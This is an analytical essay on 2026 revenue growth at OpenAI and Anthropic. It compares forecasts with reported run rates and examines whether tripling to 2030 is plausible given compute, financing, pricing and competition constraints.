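The three-month figure is safer to rely on because raising one month's growth to the twelfth power magnifies any error in the starting point, which is itself an estimate. October's annualized pace was 5.8× if the run rate at the end of September was $70 billion, but 4.1× if it was $72 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the filing with the October surge also warns that growth may slow sharply. The filing rules out a claim circulating on social media in September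 that Anthropic's run rate had already passed $100 billion.

OpenAI's revenue followed the opposite pattern, growing strongly in the third quarter and then stalling. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Those expectations must have been around $62 billion, almost exactly what Epoch AI's trend line predicted. So although OpenAI had budgeted for growth well below the trend at the start of the year, by autumn it was planning for growth close to it.

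Two flat months are too few to establish a new trend, particularly with figures this heavily rounded, but they make the February forecast look less accurate. Measured from the end of 2025, OpenAI's run rate grew at an annualized 3.1× up to September, close to the projected 3.4×, but only 2.5× up to November.

The two companies' combined revenue grew more steadily than either company's alone. In August and September, Anthropic grew slowly while OpenAI added about $10 billion to its run rate. In October, Anthropic added about $10 billion and OpenAI apparently added little or nothing. The combined total grew at an annual pace of about 2.3× in August and September and 2.6× in October. Customers switching back and forth between the two companies could produce this pattern, but revenue totals alone cannot confirm it.

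### Other forecasters

Most other forecasts were too low. OpenAI reached $39 billion about eleven months earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast. A simple extrapolation would have been much closer. OpenAI announced a run rate of $10 billion in June 2025, and growing that by 3.2× per year gives $39 billion in August 2026. This comparison slightly favors the trend line, because Epoch AI estimated the 3.2× from data that ran to August 2025, after FutureSearch had made its forecast.

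The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found the same bias across a wider set of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it was $100 billion in July. Across all the questions he scored, AI experts did better than superforecasters but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

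Epoch AI's February trend lines added up to about $125 billion at the end of October, slightly less than the actual $131 billion, but they may be too high by the end of the year. They add up to about $170 billion at the end of December. If OpenAI stays at $50 billion and Anthropic keeps growing at its July-to-October pace, the actual total will be about $144 billion. The trend lines would then be about 18% too high, and the superforecasters' figure nearly 40% too low.

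## What would tripling every year until 2030 mean, and what could prevent it?

If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate triples every year from $105 billion in August 2026, it will reach $8.5 trillion in August 2030 and about $12 trillion by the end of that year. You and Bye also describe a more ordinary path, in which growth slows from 3× per year to 2×, then 1.5×, and then the 1.2–1.3× of today's large technology companies. If each step lasts a year and the last is 1.25×, the combined run rate reaches about $1.2 trillion in August 2030. The table shows both paths in billions of dollars, along with a third that continues the August to October 2026 growth rate of about 2.4× per year.

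| August | 3× every year | 2.4× every year | Slowing from 3× to 1.25× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 2027 | 315 | 250 | 315 |
| 2028 | 945 | 605 | 630 |
| 2029 | 2,800 | 1,450 | 945 |
| 2030 | 8,500 | 3,500 | 1,200 |

Small differences in the annual growth factor compound into large differences in revenue over four years. A factor of 2.4 is only a fifth lower than 3, but revenue in 2030 would be almost 60% lower.

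The slowing path is still optimistic compared with the companies' own plans. On that path, the two companies would have combined revenue of about $590 billion in 2028. OpenAI's projections imply very roughly $145 billion that year, and Anthropic's bankers have suggested $190–200 billion, or about $340 billion in total.

*the tables have turned on ai sceptics* puts the highest annual revenue of any company today at around $800 billion. The two labs' combined revenue would pass that in mid-2028 if it kept tripling every year and in early 2029 on the slowing path, so most of the difference between the paths comes after that.

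### Comparison with the world economy

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of gross world product, so the world's annual output is somewhat above $100 trillion. A run rate of $8.5 trillion would equal 7–8% of today's output, and one of $1.2 trillion would equal about 1%.

You and Bye calculate, "very naively", that revenue would match the current world economy after about six years of tripling. They round tripling to tenfold growth every two years, which multiplies revenue by 1,000 in six years; exact tripling would take about 6.3. They call this a frame for understanding the growth rate, not a reasonable forecast. It implies that within roughly six years, either growth slows or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. If revenue triples again by August 2027, about five more years of tripling would bring it to the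 size of today's world economy.

AI revenue of $100 trillion would not mean that AI made up the whole economy, however, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts value added rather than revenue. A company's value added is its sales minus the goods and services it buys from other companies to produce them. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so a large part of what its customers pay goes to cloud providers and chipmakers, and GDP counts that money as their value added. When a bank pays for Claude, that cost also reduces the bank's own value added. Because the same money can count toward the sales of several companies, the sales of all the world's companies add up to far more than world GDP.

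Revenue can also understate the effect of AI. If a company pays $1 for AI to do work that used to cost $10, total spending falls even though the same work gets done. In an article for Epoch AI, Juniewicz and colleagues estimate that official statistics understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss value created by companies, mainly Nvidia, that design chips but outsource the manufacturing. You and Bye do not try to convert revenue into GDP, and say only that a new industry with over $10 trillion in annual sales would have a dramatic effect on the world.

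### Better models or wider adoption?

How long growth lasts depends partly on where it comes from. You and Bye distinguish progress, meaning better models, from diffusion, meaning wider use of existing models. Diffusion slows after a few years as the market fills up. Progress can keep revenue growing longer if each improvement opens a market that earlier models could not serve.

One explanation Epoch AI offers for the surge of early 2026 is that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue surged similarly after ChatGPT launched, growing more than tenfold before growth slowed to about 3× in 2024. If coding agents follow the same pattern, the current surge may already be ending.

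Adoption of a new product often follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. A series of S-curves can look like steady exponential growth if each begins before the last one flattens. But for revenue to keep tripling, each curve must also be much bigger than the last. The two labs added $75 billion to their combined run rate in the first seven months of 2026. To stay on the tripling path, they would have to add $210 billion in the year to August 2027 and $5.7 trillion in the year to August 2030. You and Bye mention two possible next thresholds, agents that can carry out large projects and the automation of office work outside coding. Only broad automation of office work looks large enough to sustain tripling in the later years.

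The slowing path requires much less. You and Bye argue that if rapid model improvement and revenue growth last until August 2027, taking the run rate above $300 billion, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if the models never improve again. The slowing path ends at roughly a trillion dollars in 2030, although adoption alone might take longer to get there.

Anthropic's customer figures show that most of its recent growth came from customers it already had. Rijo gives its net revenue retention as about 900% at the end of September 2026. On the usual definition, this means customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold over the same year, so those customers probably brought in around three-quarters of the latest quarter's revenue. Either progress or diffusion could explain this, because a company may spend nine times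 as much on better models or on giving the same models to more of its staff.

Anthropic warns in its filing that growth could slow, but this is weak evidence about when that might happen, because companies routinely list such risks before selling shares. Still, much of its revenue depends on usage and, as Ehsan points out, could fall as quickly as it rose.

The strongest reason to expect continued rapid growth is a feedback loop in which revenue pays for compute, compute produces better models, and better models bring in more revenue. AI may also be speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.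 Rijo reports that Anthropic, in its amended filing, says it thinks it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

### A model linking revenue to automation

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, has a model in which revenue depends on how capable the models are, not directly on the date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that the leading company's run rate has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points:

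run rate = R₀ × 10^(ΔE / 15)

Here R₀ is today's run rate and ΔE is the number of points gained since. The leading models gain about 15 points a year, so the formula implies tenfold growth each year. Tripling would take only 15 × log₁₀ 3, or about 7 points a year, so if the relation held, revenue would still more than triple each year even if progress slowed by half.

The model leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as the share of compute a company uses to serve customers and its profit on that service. Lifland and colleagues also doubt that the relation will stay exponential. They therefore assumed current growth of 5–7× per year for the leading company, though Anthropic's pace from July to October turned out to be only about 2.4×.

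They use the model to estimate when AI will become an "Automated Coder", meaning that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the three methods they combine is based on revenue, and it requires a guess at how much revenue a company with such a system would have. They give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, their median dates for this milestone ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. By November, everyone who wrote the update thought that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a trend fitted to 2023–2026 will be a poor guide to revenue in 2030.

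### The compute limit

OpenAI and Anthropic can currently expand faster than the supply of AI chips because they use only a small part of it. You estimates that they had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In his example, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is then:

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

This share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Soon afterwards the labs would have no compute left to take from others, and they could grow only as fast as total compute.

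You does not expect progress to stop at that point, since chips will keep improving and existing data centres can go on training new models. But sustaining 4× annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. By comparison, the hyperscalers, the large cloud and internet companies that pay for most of the construction, have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year.

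Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises a November 2026 finding that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× per year and OpenAI's 3×. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about 59% of its $17 billion revenue. If that spending grew 4× per year while revenue grew only 3×, it would exceed revenue in under two years. At least one of those rates would have to change well before 2030.

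If compute still costs 59% of revenue in 2030, the tripling path's run rate of $8.5 trillion would require about $5 trillion of compute spending a year. This is a rough calculation from Anthropic's results, not an Epoch AI estimate. It is more than fifty times what the two labs now spend, based on Anthropic's third-quarter pace of nearly $40 billion a year and the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

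Building that much capacity would be hard even with rapid growth in investment. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its data centre capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, or about $13–14 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, $5 trillion would rent about 370 gigawatts. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so 370 gigawatts would cost about $14 trillion to build. If the whole industry's capital expenditure grew 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would total about $10.5 trillion by the end of 2030, and the two labs would have to share the resulting capacity with everyone else.

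Anthropic may not always have to spend so much of its revenue on compute. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. If they cost twice as much, for example, long-term prices would have reduced compute to about 44% of revenue and lowered the figure for 2030 to $3.8 trillion. But compute's share of revenue showed no clear downward trend during 2026. Reported compute spending was about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, or 63% and 52% of revenue.

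Local opposition could also slow construction. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, describe the US midterm elections in November as showing strong opposition to AI data centres.

### Financing and purchase commitments

Money does not yet seem to be the main constraint. Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google-designed AI chips, which Anthropic leases, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

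Larger companies made this debt safer for lenders. Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors also lent $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's protection, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

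His evidence covers tens of billions of dollars, but tripling every year would require trillions. The companies behind the chip deal hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, about a twentieth of the 370 gigawatts above. Broadcom and Google cannot guarantee unlimited debt. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Investors are also less eager than they were. AFP's *Anthropic says revenue surged 1100 percent ahead of IPO* (2026) describes growing nervousness about AI spending, and Rike and Buchanan report that an OpenAI funding round fell well short of its $30 billion target.

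Anthropic's compute contracts fall far short of what annual tripling would require. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030. At the third-quarter ratio, that much compute would support about $765 billion of revenue over four and a quarter years. That averages $180 billion a year, a little over twice the run rate in October 2026.

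Anthropic has reasons not to commit to more compute. Some contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that customers would go to competitors if Anthropic bought too little compute, but that it might be unable to pay if it bought too much. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible. The commitments are therefore better read as a cautious minimum than as a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the company to need more.

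### Prices and competition

Falling prices make it harder to turn greater use into revenue. David Roodman and Lynette Bye, writing for Epoch AI in September 2026, found that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 per year. If that applied to everything the labs sell, they would have to sell 39 times as much as the year before to triple their revenue.

The labs could not supply that much. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year. If the labs sold 4.6 times as much agent work, their average price could fall by only about a third before revenue growth dropped below 3×. Tripling therefore depends on customers moving to newer, more expensive models as the old ones get cheaper. So far, demand has been strong enough. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending kept rising because usage grew faster than costs fell,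 and You found that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026.

It is less clear whether demand will keep up with the chips now on order. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents based on leading models at once. If revenue keeps tripling each year, the two labs would have a combined run rate of about $500 billion at the end of 2027. If they ran all of those agents, they would need to earn only $3,000–15,000 per agent per year, far less than an office worker's salary in a rich country. That price looks achievable if there is enough useful work for tens of millions of agents.

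Cheaper models have taken little revenue from the two leaders so far. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Cheaper models could have a larger effect on prices, because customers can switch to them when a task no longer needs the best model.

Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic can also slow one company's growth without reducing their combined revenue. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter partly to its own disappointing models and a strong model from OpenAI. Revenue from customers who switched to OpenAI would still count towards the combined run rate, though that total could suffer if the two companies cut prices to compete.
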